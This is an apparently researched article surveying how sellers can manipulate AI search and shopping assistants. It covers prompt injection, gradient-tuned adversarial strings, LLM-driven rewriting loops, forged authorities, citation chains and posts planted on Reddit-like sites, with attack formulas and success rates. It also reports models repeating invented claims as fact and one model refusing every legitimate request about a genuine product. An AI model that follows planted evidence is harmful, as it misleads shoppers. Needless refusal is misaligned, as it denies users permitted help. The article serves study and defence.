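| Web browsing | Written against an older Claude model | 2.64% | 0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Software trained on the test tasks | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Coding | Stronger software trained on the test tasks | 56.87% | 12.80% |

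Resistance to these attacks improved rapidly in 2026. According to VentureBeat, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, when it was tested in screen-based computer use without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker's success rate reached 78.6%. Against Fable 5.1, the attacker succeeded on only two of 14 test tasks within 200 attempts. The gap is large, though the attacks may have changed between the two tests.

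Other companies' models did much worse on the fixed set of attacks, which the security company Gray Swan ran. After 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases, compared with 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's own October figure for GPT-6 Sol, which means that nearly 3% of attacks succeeded. That figure comes from a different test, so it can't be used to compare GPT-6 Sol with Claude.

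The high coding figure is due to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over from Fable 5.1 when a filter flags a request as possible hacking. All the successful attacks in that test came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. An assistant that can switch between models is therefore only as resistant as the weakest of them, and a retailer that runs its shopping assistant on a small, cheap model cannot assume that it is as resistant as the best model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version in November.

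Anthropic considers its strongest attack software unrealistic, because real attackers usually cannot practise on the system they want to fool and risk detection if they keep trying. That is reasonable for someone who wants to break into a company's private coding system, but less so for a seller, who can ask a public assistant about coffee machines as often as they like and adjust a page in response.

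A bigger difficulty is that these tests hardly cover biased recommendations. Gray Swan's scenarios involve harmful actions that can't be undone, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. One of Anthropic's safeguards blocks dangerous actions, which don't include recommending the wrong camera. The other looks for text that resembles an injected instruction, so it might catch an order to recommend the Brewline but isn't designed to flag an invented award.

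Still, crude hidden commands are probably wasted effort on the best models today. The leading commercial models rarely followed the commands that Khodayari and colleagues collected, and hidden text also had little success in SearchGEO, a later experiment on search assistants. Sellers have more to gain from text that the model treats as information about the product.

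## Wording tuned by algorithm to raise a product's rank

A seller who wants a model to favour a listing can try different wordings and keep whichever works best. A program can do this much faster. Some programs use the internal calculations of an open model, one whose files anyone can download. Others use only the model's answers, which any customer can see.

### Searching with an open model's calculations

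Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, gave Llama 2, an open model from Meta, a made-up catalogue of ten coffee machines and asked it for an affordable one. In their main test, they promoted the ColdBrew Master, which cost $199 and almost never appeared in the model's answers. They added a short string of text to its entry, and an algorithm kept changing the string until the model listed the machine first.

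The algorithm needs a number that shows whether a string is getting closer to working, even while the product is still missing from the answer. Kumar and Lakkaraju used the probability that the answer begins with the target product:

Loss(s) = −log P(y | x(s))

Here s is the added string, and x(s) is everything the model reads: the developer's instructions, the ten entries with s inserted in one of them, and the shopper's question. The seller wants the answer to open with y, "1. ColdBrew Master", and P is the probability that the model writes y after reading x(s). The logarithm and minus sign turn a high probability into a low loss. With natural logarithms, the loss is 4.6 when y has a 1% chance, 0.7 at 50% and 0 at 100%. The algorithm searches for the string with the lowest loss.

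The algorithm uses the gradient to narrow its search, because there are far too many possible strings to try them all. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have a vocabulary of tens of thousands of them. For each position in the string, the gradient estimates how much a different token would lower the loss. The algorithm picks a position, swaps in one of the most promising tokens and repeats. Only someone with the model's files can calculate the gradient. Other researchers had developed this technique to make chatbots ignore their safety training.

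After 100 rounds of tuning, the ColdBrew Master went from unranked to first place, and it stayed there in most of the 200 test answers. One answer described the $199 machine as "relatively inexpensive" and left out a French press that cost $29.

At first, the algorithm tuned the string with the products always listed in the same order. When Kumar and Lakkaraju then shuffled the list, the string improved the machine's rank in only about 40% of tests and made almost no difference in the rest. The string for a second machine, an $89 model that usually ranked second, lowered its rank about as often as it raised it after shuffling. The algorithm had partly tuned the wording to one product order. Shuffling the list during tuning too produced much more reliable strings.

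The finished strings were gibberish, a jumble of word fragments, stray punctuation and bits of other languages. This is unsurprising, since nothing in the loss rewards making sense. A shopper who saw such a string would be suspicious, and software can detect it by measuring perplexity:

Perplexity = e^(−average log-probability per token)

A perplexity of 30 means that each token is, on average, about as hard to predict as a choice among 30 equally likely tokens. *StealthRank* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports perplexities between about 2,400 and 143,000 for strings from Kumar and Lakkaraju's method on the same kind of catalogue.

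### Making the text readable and less obvious

StealthRank, the method that Tang and colleagues proposed, adds two terms to the loss:

Total loss = a × ranking loss + b × fluency loss + c × penalty for telltale words

The ranking loss is the same as Kumar and Lakkaraju's. The fluency loss is high when a language model gives the chosen words a low probability in that place. The last term penalizes words such as "top" and "recommend", which a filter might look for. The weights a, b and c set how much each term counts.

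The researchers varied these weights in a test with ten coffee machines and the open model Llama 3.1 8B. With all three terms, the target's average rank was 1.2, and 6% of the texts that reached first place contained a telltale word. With no penalty for such words and a high weight on fluency, the average rank was 1.1, but 88% of the first-place texts contained one. A very heavy penalty raised perplexity from 72 to 115 and worsened the average rank to 1.8. The differences in rank are small compared with the variation between runs, so avoiding sales language seems to have harmed readability more than rank.

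In 183 comparisons, people overwhelmingly found StealthRank's texts more fluent than the gibberish, but this is a weak test of readability. Some of its successful texts still had doubled articles and sentences with no clear point. A one-word change could also undo their effect. In one case, a camera that had ranked first disappeared from the answer when the word "a" was replaced with "user".

Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, built the text one token at a time, choosing each token in two stages. Their program first uses the gradient to shortlist tokens that might improve the product's rank and also read naturally. It then calculates each candidate's actual effect on rank and readability, and picks one with some randomness. Readability counts for more when the next word is almost certain, as it might be after "stainless", and rank counts for more when many words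 would fit.

Both teams used the same invented books, cameras and coffee machines and the same four small open models, but got very different results. The table shows the target product's rank in lists of ten, averaged over the four models.

| Method | Tang and colleagues' test | Xing and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish strings | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| StealthRank | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| Two-stage search | Not tested | 3.7 |

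Xing and colleagues treat 5.5, the average rank of a randomly placed product, as the result without an attack. By that standard, StealthRank did not improve products' rank in their test. The true baseline may be somewhat higher, because in one example they assign an omitted product a rank of 11.

Xing and colleagues shuffled the products for every run because, they say, earlier tests had always put the target last. But Tang and colleagues report that they also tested with random positions, so shuffling can't be the whole explanation. Tang's team kept the best-ranking text from each round of the search, which may have favoured lucky results. The two teams even share a member, so a figure from a single laboratory in this field deserves some caution.

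Xing and colleagues found that aiming for readable text improved a product's rank on Llama 3.1 8B, even though it left the program fewer words to choose from. Their full method reached an average rank of 3.7 with a perplexity of 14. Without the readability aim, the rank worsened to 5.0 and perplexity rose to 75, apparently because the shortlist changed so much from step to step that the search had trouble settling. Optimizing for readability alone gave a rank of 5.8, and even the full method sometimes produced a pleasant sentence about a camera's uses that had no effect on its rank.

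One text that moved an invented novel to first place claimed that the book had won the Pulitzer Prize. The program was searching for readable words that raise a product's rank. A false credential fits that description well, so the program produced one without being told to.

These methods need an open model to tune the wording on, and it is doubtful whether that wording works on other models. Text that Xing and colleagues tuned on the small Llama model reached an average rank of only 5.8 on GPT-5.1.

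### Learning from the answers alone

Sellers don't have the weights of ChatGPT or Claude, but they can query these assistants. In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) replaced the gradient with a second language model that writes several versions of the planted text. A program inserts each version into the product's page, prompts the target model for a recommendation and records where the product appears. The program keeps only the most successful texts, and the second model uses the results to work out improvements and write new versions.

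The researchers collected manufacturers' web pages for 50 types of product, with eight real products of each type, and tried to promote whichever one ranked lowest. The product that an answer names first gets 8 points, the next gets 7 and so on, and an omitted product gets none. They then measured how much of the possible improvement the attack achieved:

Share of possible gain = (score after − score before) ÷ (8 − score before)

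A tablet that rises from 2 points to 7 has gained 5 of a possible 6 points, or 83%. The average share of the possible gain was 96% for Llama 3 70B, 83% for GPT-4 Turbo, 76% for Mixtral 8x22B and 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers also put altered pages online and told Sonar, a Perplexity model that can read the web, to read them. Text tuned against GPT-4 Turbo achieved 54% of the possible gain with Sonar.

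The GPT-4 Turbo figure is surprising because, in another experiment, they swapped product names and page contents and found that the model ranked products largely by name and made little use of the contents. But the attack texts were prompt injections, and a model can follow an instruction on a page while ignoring the page's description of a tablet. The leading models now resist such instructions much better, so these 2024 figures probably overstate what the same texts could do today.

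The orders were also easy to spot. When Tang and colleagues ran this method on their four small models, the text was more fluent than StealthRank's, but about two-thirds of it contained words or phrases from their list of telltale language, such as "top choice".

*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop for writing arguments and reviews. The method, CORE, starts with the ranking the seller wants and has a model write a case for it. CORE then adds this text to the product's listing, gets a new ranking from the model under attack, compares it with the desired one and revises the text. One version gives reasons for preferring the product. Another turns those reasons into a review by someone who has supposedly bought it and compared it with alternatives.

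Researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3 on Amazon's top ten results for each of 3,000 products, always promoting the last of the ten. The more effective kind of text moved that product to first place in 80.3% of tests on average and into the top three in 86.6%.

In tests on home and kitchen products, gibberish strings that the researchers tuned on a small open model put the last product first 31% to 34% of the time, depending on the model tested. Written reasons did so 77% to 84% of the time, and invented reviews 79% to 84%. Across all product types, the strings had perplexities of 1,000 to 2,000, while the reviews stayed close to the 30 or so of ordinary listings. As in Xing and colleagues' test, the more readable text was also more effective.

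In CORE's tests, the last-listed product never reached the top five without added text, for any of the four models or in any product category. The researchers conclude that the models largely follow Amazon's order. If so, the models were hardly comparing the products, and almost any argument in one listing might have stood out. CORE's headline success rates compare the tuned text with an unaltered listing, so they don't show how much honest copy of the same length would have achieved. There is also a commercial interest, as the University of Illinois project page for CORE links to TopCited.AI, a GEO platform built from the laboratory's work.

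### Testing edits on real web pages

In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to how a search assistant works. They asked two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, for ranked lists of restaurants, hotels and wildlife tours in real cities, and saved the full text of the pages that the models' searches returned. They then edited one saved page and gave the whole set back to the model with everything else unchanged, so any consistent change in the ranking came from the edit.

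An attacking model had up to 20 attempts to put a chosen business first. After each attempt, a judging model reported the business's new rank, and the attacker revised its edit. The researchers ran this loop with 23 kinds of edit, including visible claims, visible commands and text in parts of a page that visitors don't normally see.

The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials, but in none of the 160 answers based on the original pages. The researchers retested each of the 62 successful edits ten times in fresh sessions, and the business came first in 80.5% of the answers (94% for Haiku and 58% for Sonnet). Retesting matters because a search that stops at its first success will sometimes stop at a chance result.

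The attacker succeeded in 10 of 12 trials by adding false claims to the visible text, such as a ranking or a list with the business at the top, but in only 2 of 12 by putting commands there. Sonnet sometimes identified a command as an embedded instruction and named the page it came from, but neither model consistently identified false claims as manipulation.

In one trial with Sonnet, the attacker was promoting a tour operator that was missing from the original answer. General praise got the operator a brief mention. Because Sonnet was citing review scores and rankings for the rivals, the attacker invented similar figures for the operator, which rose to second place. When the attacker repeated the claims on many more links, the operator disappeared from the ranking, perhaps because the page now looked like spam. After the attacker removed the repetition, the operator came first. Sonnet now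 stated the invented ranking as fact, whereas it had written that the operator "markets itself as" top-rated when ranking it second.

Twelve trials succeeded at the first attempt, so repeated attempts account for most of the 62. The experiment can't show whether the attacker learned from its failures or just had more chances to get lucky, because the researchers didn't run a version without feedback. The tour operator example suggests some learning, but it is only one case.

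### How close the tests come to a real search

In all six studies, the model receives the promoted product's text every time, so the success rates apply only once a real search has passed the page to the model. The tuned wording may also change how often a search returns the page. Pfrommer and colleagues' preliminary check suggested that their additions barely changed how a search by meaning would represent a page, but in the SAGEO Arena experiments, rewriting the body of a page made a search slightly less likely to return it.

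These tests also kept the competition fixed. Jin and colleagues tuned each text against a known list of ten products, and Caville and colleagues left every other page unchanged. A live assistant may retrieve different pages each time, and two runs of the same ChatGPT question often cite mostly different websites. Changing the product order spoiled many of Kumar and Lakkaraju's strings, so new competitors could well spoil other tuned text. An invented award should work more reliably than gibberish, since it would count in a product's favor whatever the competitors were, but none of these studies tested that directly.

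Caville and colleagues also gave the attacker access that many sellers lack. In six of their eight combinations of question and model, the attacker edited an independent blog or guide, so a real seller would have needed the owner's help or another way to add text. In every study, only one seller manipulated the results.

The evidence is limited by sample size and by the models tested. Kumar and Lakkaraju report on only two products. The 124 SIREN trials come from only four questions and two models, and success rates ranged from 26% to 100% across the eight question-model combinations. StealthRank and the two-stage method were tested mainly on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind the major assistants. CORE's sample is much larger, but its models date from 2024 and 2025.

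In some ways, though, a real seller would have it easier than the researchers. Pfrommer and colleagues kept their search short to save money because they had 50 products to promote for each model, whereas a seller can spend its whole budget on one. A seller could also save the pages that an assistant cites, test edits privately through a model provider's paid interface, as Caville and colleagues did, and publish only the version that works.

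## Invented authority and false agreement among sources

A false award can lead an assistant to recommend the Brewline 4, even if the page contains no command to the model. The seller can also invent the organization that gave the award and write other pages that seem to confirm it.

In March 2026, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, showed on television how fake articles can sway AI assistants. City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) describes how an industry insider made up a fitness bracelet, the Apollo-9, and used a commercial program called Liqing GEO to write articles about it. The bracelet's advertised features included "quantum entanglement sensing", according to China Media Project (2026). Two hours after the program published two of the articles, the insider asked an assistant about the Apollo-9 by name, and it repeated the false claims. This test was easy because presumably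 no other page mentioned the product. Over the next three days, the program published 11 more articles, including fake expert reviews, industry rankings and user testimonials. The insider then asked several assistants to recommend a smart health bracelet, and two of them listed the Apollo-9 prominently.

The manager of one GEO provider told the reporters that the key was to "build a sufficient evidence chain", so that an assistant comparing several sources finds that they agree. The demonstration shows that this can work on the live web, but the reports give no count of failed attempts, so it is unclear how often it does. CCTV also did not name the two assistants, as TechRepublic's *China Probe* points out. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reported Alibaba's reply that such methods did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. That may be true, but the method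 works by changing what a model reads. In June, Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found that providers were still selling similar services after the publicity, under names such as "source management".

### SearchGEO

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, measured how often planted evidence succeeds. Their test, SearchGEO, has 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, legal matters and consumer technology. For each question they invented a product or service and a claim to promote it. They saved Google's top ten results and replaced either the first result or the first three with planted pages.

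Thirteen backend models, each able to run several searches, answered every question once with the real results and once under each of six attacks. A judging model classified each answer by whether it recommended the invented product. A recommendation counted as an endorsement even if it came with a caveat such as "consult your doctor". The table gives averages over the 13 models, whose overall rates ranged from 0% to 31.4%.

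| Attack | What the researchers planted | Endorsements |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden command | An instruction in parts of the page that visitors do not see | 0.3% |
| Hidden evidence | A false finding in the same places | 2.4% |
| Misleading snippet | A search extract that praises the product, attached to a neutral page | 1.2% |
| Forged institution | One page with invented credentials, such as a review in a fake journal | 14.2% |
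| False agreement | Three pages of different types that support the claim without citing one another | 24.8% |
| Citation chain | A forged authority, a review that cites it and a forum thread that cites both | 37.2% |

When the models had only the real results, none of their 572 answers recommended an invented product, so the planted pages account for all the endorsements.

The two hidden-text attacks used the same hiding places and differed only in the content of the text. Gemini-3-Flash endorsed the product in 1 of 44 cases when the hidden text contained an order, and in 8 of 44 when it described a false study. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety training covers instructions, which a model can recognize and refuse, but largely does not cover false evidence.

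The forged institutions did well considering that the researchers did not allow themselves to use real government or university addresses. They had to make up plausible names, and in some cases the "authority" was only an invented expert posting on Reddit. The citation chain succeeded in 66% of cases on consumer technology, 42% on legal questions, 23% on health and 18% on finance. Models may treat health and finance more cautiously, or may have learned the standard answers better. The consumer-technology figure is probably the closest guide for sellers of ordinary products.

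As in most of the earlier tests, the models were practically certain to be shown the planted pages, because the test software sent each model's first search to the altered list. A real seller would have to get up to three pages into Google's top ten. The pages' position in the list seems to matter little. On Gemini-3-Flash, the false-agreement attack succeeded 77% of the time with its pages at the top of the list, 64% in the middle and 77% at the bottom, and differences of that size could be due to chance.

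The judging is a weaker point because GPT-5.4-mini wrote the planted pages, judged the answers and was also one of the 13 models tested, where it had the second-lowest endorsement rate. Claude Opus 4.7 rejudged a sample of GPT-5.4-mini's answers and agreed with every verdict. But GPT-5.4-mini had endorsed the product in only two of 264 attacks, so the sample contained hardly any endorsements to check, and it included no answers from the other models. The ranking of the attacks is probably reliable, because the same judge scored them all and the gaps are wide, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

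### More sources, or more copies?

The false-agreement attack used three pages and the forged institution only one, so part of its advantage might come from volume. Chen and colleagues tested this on Gemini-3-Flash. False agreement succeeded in 39% of cases with one source, 55% with two distinct sources and 77% with three. When they repeated a single forged institution's page two or three times, the success rate stayed about the same. Each figure is based on about 44 questions, which is enough to rule out chance for the rise from 39% to 77%. However, the copies and the distinct sources came from different attacks, so the texts differed in more than their number.

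Other researchers have found that plain repetition does sway models. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people, products and places, one version from a government agency and the other from a social media user. Most models favoured the agency, but when the same user's version appeared twice, all 13 favoured the user. Naming two users above a single copy of the text had much less effect, so the models were responding mainly to repeated words rather than to the number of supporters. The models were older and had to pick an answer without reasoning first.

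In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found both patterns in one experiment. They showed four models news reports containing 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
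|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Identical copies from different outlets had a large effect on the two small models. The rise from 64% to 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro could be chance, but that model accepted every claim that was worded three different ways. This fits the SearchGEO result for a later Gemini model. Better models may have learned to discount word-for-word copies, but that gives little protection because any seller can use a program to reword an article.

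*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer agents on a collection of about 72,000 real web pages and 770 planted ones promoting invented brands. The experiment kept the number of planted pages fixed and changed only how well supported the claim looked. In the first version, personal and community posts simply asserted the claim. In the second, the claim appeared in buying guides and rankings. In the third, the pages added certifications, test reports and customer feedback.

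Among runs in which the agent saw a planted page about the brand, the average endorsement rate was already 43% with bare assertion, and rose to 48% and 51% in the two versions with extra support. The change varied widely by model. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 30% to 52%, while Kimi-K3 showed no rise. Extra support had a clearer effect on the agents' ability to identify the evidence as unreliable, which fell from 1.02 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 2. Bi and colleagues call this the "corroboration trap". With ordinary instructions, the agents both looked for independent evidence about the brand and opened a new page containing some in only about 2% of these runs.

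### Why three reports can count as one

Agreement among sources is normally good evidence. Suppose a shopper initially gives the Brewline 4 a 20% chance of being reliable, or odds of 1 to 4. Honest testers praise 60% of reliable machines and 20% of unreliable ones, so praise from one tester is three times as likely if the machine is reliable. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that ratio for each independent report:

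Odds after three reports = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

One favourable report raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. Three reports raise them to 27 to 4 (1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3), a probability of 87%.

This multiplication is valid only if the testers reached their verdicts separately. If one person tested the machine and wrote all three reports under different names, the second and third would repeat the first whether or not the machine was reliable. Their ratios are therefore 1, and the probability stays at 43% after the first report. If that person is the maker, who would praise the machine in any case, the first ratio is also 1 and the probability should stay at 20%.

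An assistant seldom knows who wrote a report, but even a slight suspicion should make a large difference. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the maker planted all the reports, regardless of the machine's quality. The probability of seeing three favourable reports is then:

If the machine is reliable: 0.9 × 0.6³ + 0.1 = 0.294

If it is unreliable: 0.9 × 0.2³ + 0.1 = 0.107

The ratio is about 2.7, so the three reports are slightly weaker evidence than one report from a tester known to be honest. With ten unanimous reports the ratio falls to 1.05, because ten planted reports always agree and ten honest testers rarely do. The ratio falls more slowly if honest testers nearly always praise a reliable machine, but enough unanimous praise for an unknown brand should still raise suspicion. Gemini-3-Flash instead became more likely to endorse the product with each source that Chen and colleagues added.

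Real reports are often only partly dependent. Two magazines might each test a Brewline from the same faulty batch, for example. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for numerical estimates whose errors follow a normal distribution with equal spread:

Equivalent number of independent reports = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of reports and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Three reports provide as much evidence as 3 independent reports when ρ is 0, 1.5 when it is 0.5 and 1 when it is 1. Counting each source once is therefore right for pure copies but discards evidence otherwise. Shao and colleagues gave this rule to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in a test where reports from the same source erred independently. Both models followed it almost perfectly, and their answers moved further from the correct probability.

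Some models do account for a shared origin when the text states it. As the table shows, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted no false claims once a note explained that the copies came from one wire story. The scenarios in *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) stated which original observation each report came from. When a second speaker relayed the same observation as the first, the share of Qwen3.5-27B's answers that favoured the claim changed by 6 percentage points. When the second speaker had a separate observation, the share changed by another 59 points, and the corresponding change for GPT-5.4 was 75 points. Sensitivity varied greatly between models and between tests of the same model.

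Sellers don't attach such notes to planted pages, but they may attach false ones. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed origin changes how much weight a model gives to a message, even when nothing confirms that origin. But Metales and colleagues found that a false note calling the copies independent did not significantly increase acceptance.

Missing information can't be the whole explanation, because the citation chain in SearchGEO was more convincing on average than three pages that seem unconnected. The review in the chain cites the forged authority and the forum thread cites both, so a careful reader can see that everything may rest on one page. By the reasoning above, this should have made the chain less convincing. Chen and colleagues suggest that most models need an authority as well as agreement before they endorse an unfamiliar name. They did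 not test the same three pages without the citations, so it is unclear how much the citations contributed.

### Answers that shift without endorsing

An attack can change an answer without producing an endorsement. If the assistant used to ignore the Brewline and now describes it as a promising option that some testers like, the maker has gained something. Chen and colleagues scored every answer from 0, for full agreement with a reference answer, to 1, for full adoption of the attacker's claim. A neutral mention of the product scores 0.25, and presenting it as one serious option among several scores 0.5. The researchers then subtracted the same model's score on the same question with the real results. They call a rise of at least 0.3 without an endorsement a "silent shift".

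Among failed attacks, silent shifts occurred in 15.0% of cases for the citation chain, 9.6% for the forged institution, 8.8% for false agreement and 2.5% for hidden commands. Hidden commands almost never worked, so 2.5% is probably a fair estimate of how often answers shift this much for other reasons, such as ordinary variation between runs. The citation chain's rate is about 12 percentage points above that baseline. Most failed attacks changed nothing, and the average shift across all of them was close to zero.

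Some of these cases may also be errors by the judge, which scored the shift and classified endorsements separately. It classed a few answers as non-endorsements even though they had shifted by more than 0.9, and the scale reserves such high scores for answers that recommend the product.

Asking an assistant to review its own answer would not reliably expose the problem. Chen and colleagues had each model rate the credibility of its own answers to the consumer-technology questions, without reminding it of the attack. When the attack had succeeded, the models gave their answers an average of 0.61 out of 1, while GPT-5.4-mini, which saw the same questions and answers, gave them 0.30. The two ratings were nearly equal when the attack had failed.

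### Rejecting genuine products

The opposite error is to treat a real product as a fake. SearchGEO's main test cannot detect this error because every promoted product was invented. A model that never recommended an unfamiliar name would get a perfect score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got one, endorsing none of the promoted products in 264 attacks. In many cases it said the planted pages might be a coordinated campaign and relied on the other results, which is what a user would want.

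Chen and colleagues ran a smaller test with OpenClaw, a real open-source assistant that users can extend with add-ons called skills. They asked models which skill to install for ten high-stakes tasks, such as running a payroll. With only genuine search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer for any of the ten, and in eight cases it denied that OpenClaw or a suitable skill was legitimate. GPT-5.4-mini gave a reasonable answer every time. When the researchers added three planted sources praising an invented skill, Claude still refused all ten requests, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended the fake skill in all ten and supplied the command to install it.

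The stakes seem to explain part of Claude's caution. In four milder versions, where the skill would only read information and not act on it, Claude never denied that OpenClaw was genuine, though it gave no useful answer in three of them. It also made no false rejections in three questions about Hermes Agent, a similar product, or in eight about other developer tools. The error may be specific to OpenClaw, but the samples are too small to show how common it is elsewhere.

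A new espresso machine from an honest small company has an unfamiliar name and few independent reviews, just like an invented one. If assistants respond to planted evidence by distrusting every unfamiliar product, established brands benefit and shoppers lose some good options. Honest small companies may then have a stronger reason to plant reviews of their own.

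## Planting claims on sites that assistants already cite

The maker of the Brewline 4 can publish invented reviews on its own website, but they have no effect until a search returns them. A new page from an unknown company competes with magazines, shops and forums for a few places in the results. A Reddit thread about espresso machines may already be in those results, and a comment added to it can reach the model with the rest of the thread. The comment also looks more like an owner's opinion than the same sentence would under the maker's own web address.

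Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested how much the choice of site matters. They wrote five pairs of articles about little-known travel destinations, keeping the two articles in each pair similar in structure and length. They posted one on a site that search assistants often cite and the other on a site that the assistants rarely or never cite. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site appeared in an answer first. The researchers then added more articles to the rarely cited sites. The most successful of these sites needed 20 articles before any assistant cited one. A WordPress site the researchers hosted themselves got no citations within a week, even with 40 articles.

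Five pairs are too few to estimate how many articles on one kind of site match one article on the other, especially as each pair covered a different destination. Well-known companies can also do better on their own sites. ChatGPT, for example, cites Shopify's lists of the best products. Using someone else's site probably helps unknown sellers most.

Many of the sites that assistants cite let almost anyone publish. Liu and colleagues put 120 questions to ten search assistants: ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese services. For each assistant, six to ten of the ten most-cited domains accepted posts from ordinary users, though not every cited page on those domains was user-written. They then tried to open accounts and publish harmless test posts on 22 sites. The barriers to both steps were low or medium on 15 sites, and reviews delayed posts by minutes at most on 18.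 Reddit was stricter, requiring new accounts to earn a reputation score first, and its moderators were likely to delete unwelcome posts.

Commercial vendors choose sites for similar reasons. An employee of one Chinese GEO provider told Beijing Youth Daily that the company pays news sites to carry articles because models give established media more weight. The employee said it also posts through self-publishing accounts on web portals, which cost less and accept material that news sites would reject. The operator of Liqing GEO, the program used in the Apollo-9 demonstration, said in Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?* that some websites now run hundreds of paid articles a day at a few tens of yuan each.

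In exchange, the seller gives up control. A moderator can delete the comment, another user can contradict it, and the rest of the thread may recommend a different machine.

### Thirteen words on a recurring page

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, whose invented restaurant Sol Azteca appeared earlier, measured this kind of attack, which they call Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP). They gave three open-source deep-research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions on 11 topics, including dating apps, antivirus software and how to cancel a cable subscription.

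These agents write their own search queries, so an attacker can't know them in advance. But different queries often lead to the same pages. User-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the pages that the agents retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-generated page that came up for two or more questions.

For each agent and topic, Zhang and colleagues chose the user-generated page that had come up most often. They wrote a sentence of about 13 words promoting an invented product or service. To avoid polluting the live web, they used software that intercepted search results and added the sentence to the chosen page's snippet whenever that page appeared. The last column of the table shows the result when they altered the three most frequent pages instead of one.

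| Agent | Exposure | Mention given exposure | Mention in all reports | Mention in all reports, three pages altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% | 41% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% | 46% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% | 33% |

The paper's abstract calls the figures in the second column citation rates, but its results table shows they are mention rates. So a single altered page put an invented name into a fifth to a third of all reports, or slightly more for STORM. A mention is not always an endorsement, although several of the published examples recommend the product.

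Zhang and colleagues call exposure the bottleneck, which is true of citations in Co-STORM, because it cited the altered page every time a search returned it. For mentions, however, all three agents lost a larger proportion of cases after exposure than before it. OmniThink probably did best because its selection of the best-matching pieces of text sometimes left out the planted sentence.

The exposure figures are probably higher than a real seller could achieve. The researchers picked their target pages from the agents' search records for the same questions, whereas a seller can see only the results of an ordinary search or the pages an assistant cites. The test also assumed that the new sentence would appear in the snippet, but the search engine shows only about 25 words of a long thread and may not include a recent comment.

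A second test avoided the snippet problem by giving the agents full Reddit threads. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of up to three threads per topic, the least favourable position for an attacker. The invented name then appeared in 19% of all Co-STORM reports, 31% of STORM reports and 18% of OmniThink reports. These rates are lower than with three altered snippets, but still considerable given how little of the retrieved text was changed.

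Success varied widely by topic. When a search returned the altered page for a question about alternatives to the AAA, an American roadside-assistance club, Co-STORM named the invented service in 67% of its reports and STORM in all of its reports. For cryptocurrency, the rates were 30% and 0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an unknown towing service fits into a list of alternatives, while an unknown coin arouses more suspicion. The rates were also low, at 14% and 18%, for questions about which of two named vacuum cleaners was better, probably because someone who asks about two products has little use for a third.

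Most topics had only 11 questions, so these percentages are rough. For example, Co-STORM named the invented cable-cancellation service in 41% of exposed reports in the main test. It did so in 72% in a separate test of text length on the same topic, again with about 13 words. Chance or a small difference in wording could explain the gap. The second test also suggests that a text can be too short. With only eight words, the rates were 15% for Co-STORM, 43% for STORM and 25% for OmniThink, although the agents still usually cited the page.

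A page that recurs in one set of searches may not recur in the next. In the initial runs, OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions about the two vacuum cleaners. In the attack test, however, the researchers recorded no exposure for that agent and topic, possibly because the search results had changed. They did not study how long a page keeps recurring.

All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a newer model might be harder to mislead. But the much newer agents that Bi and colleagues tested also often endorsed invented brands based on unsupported claims in community posts, so better models don't remove the problem.

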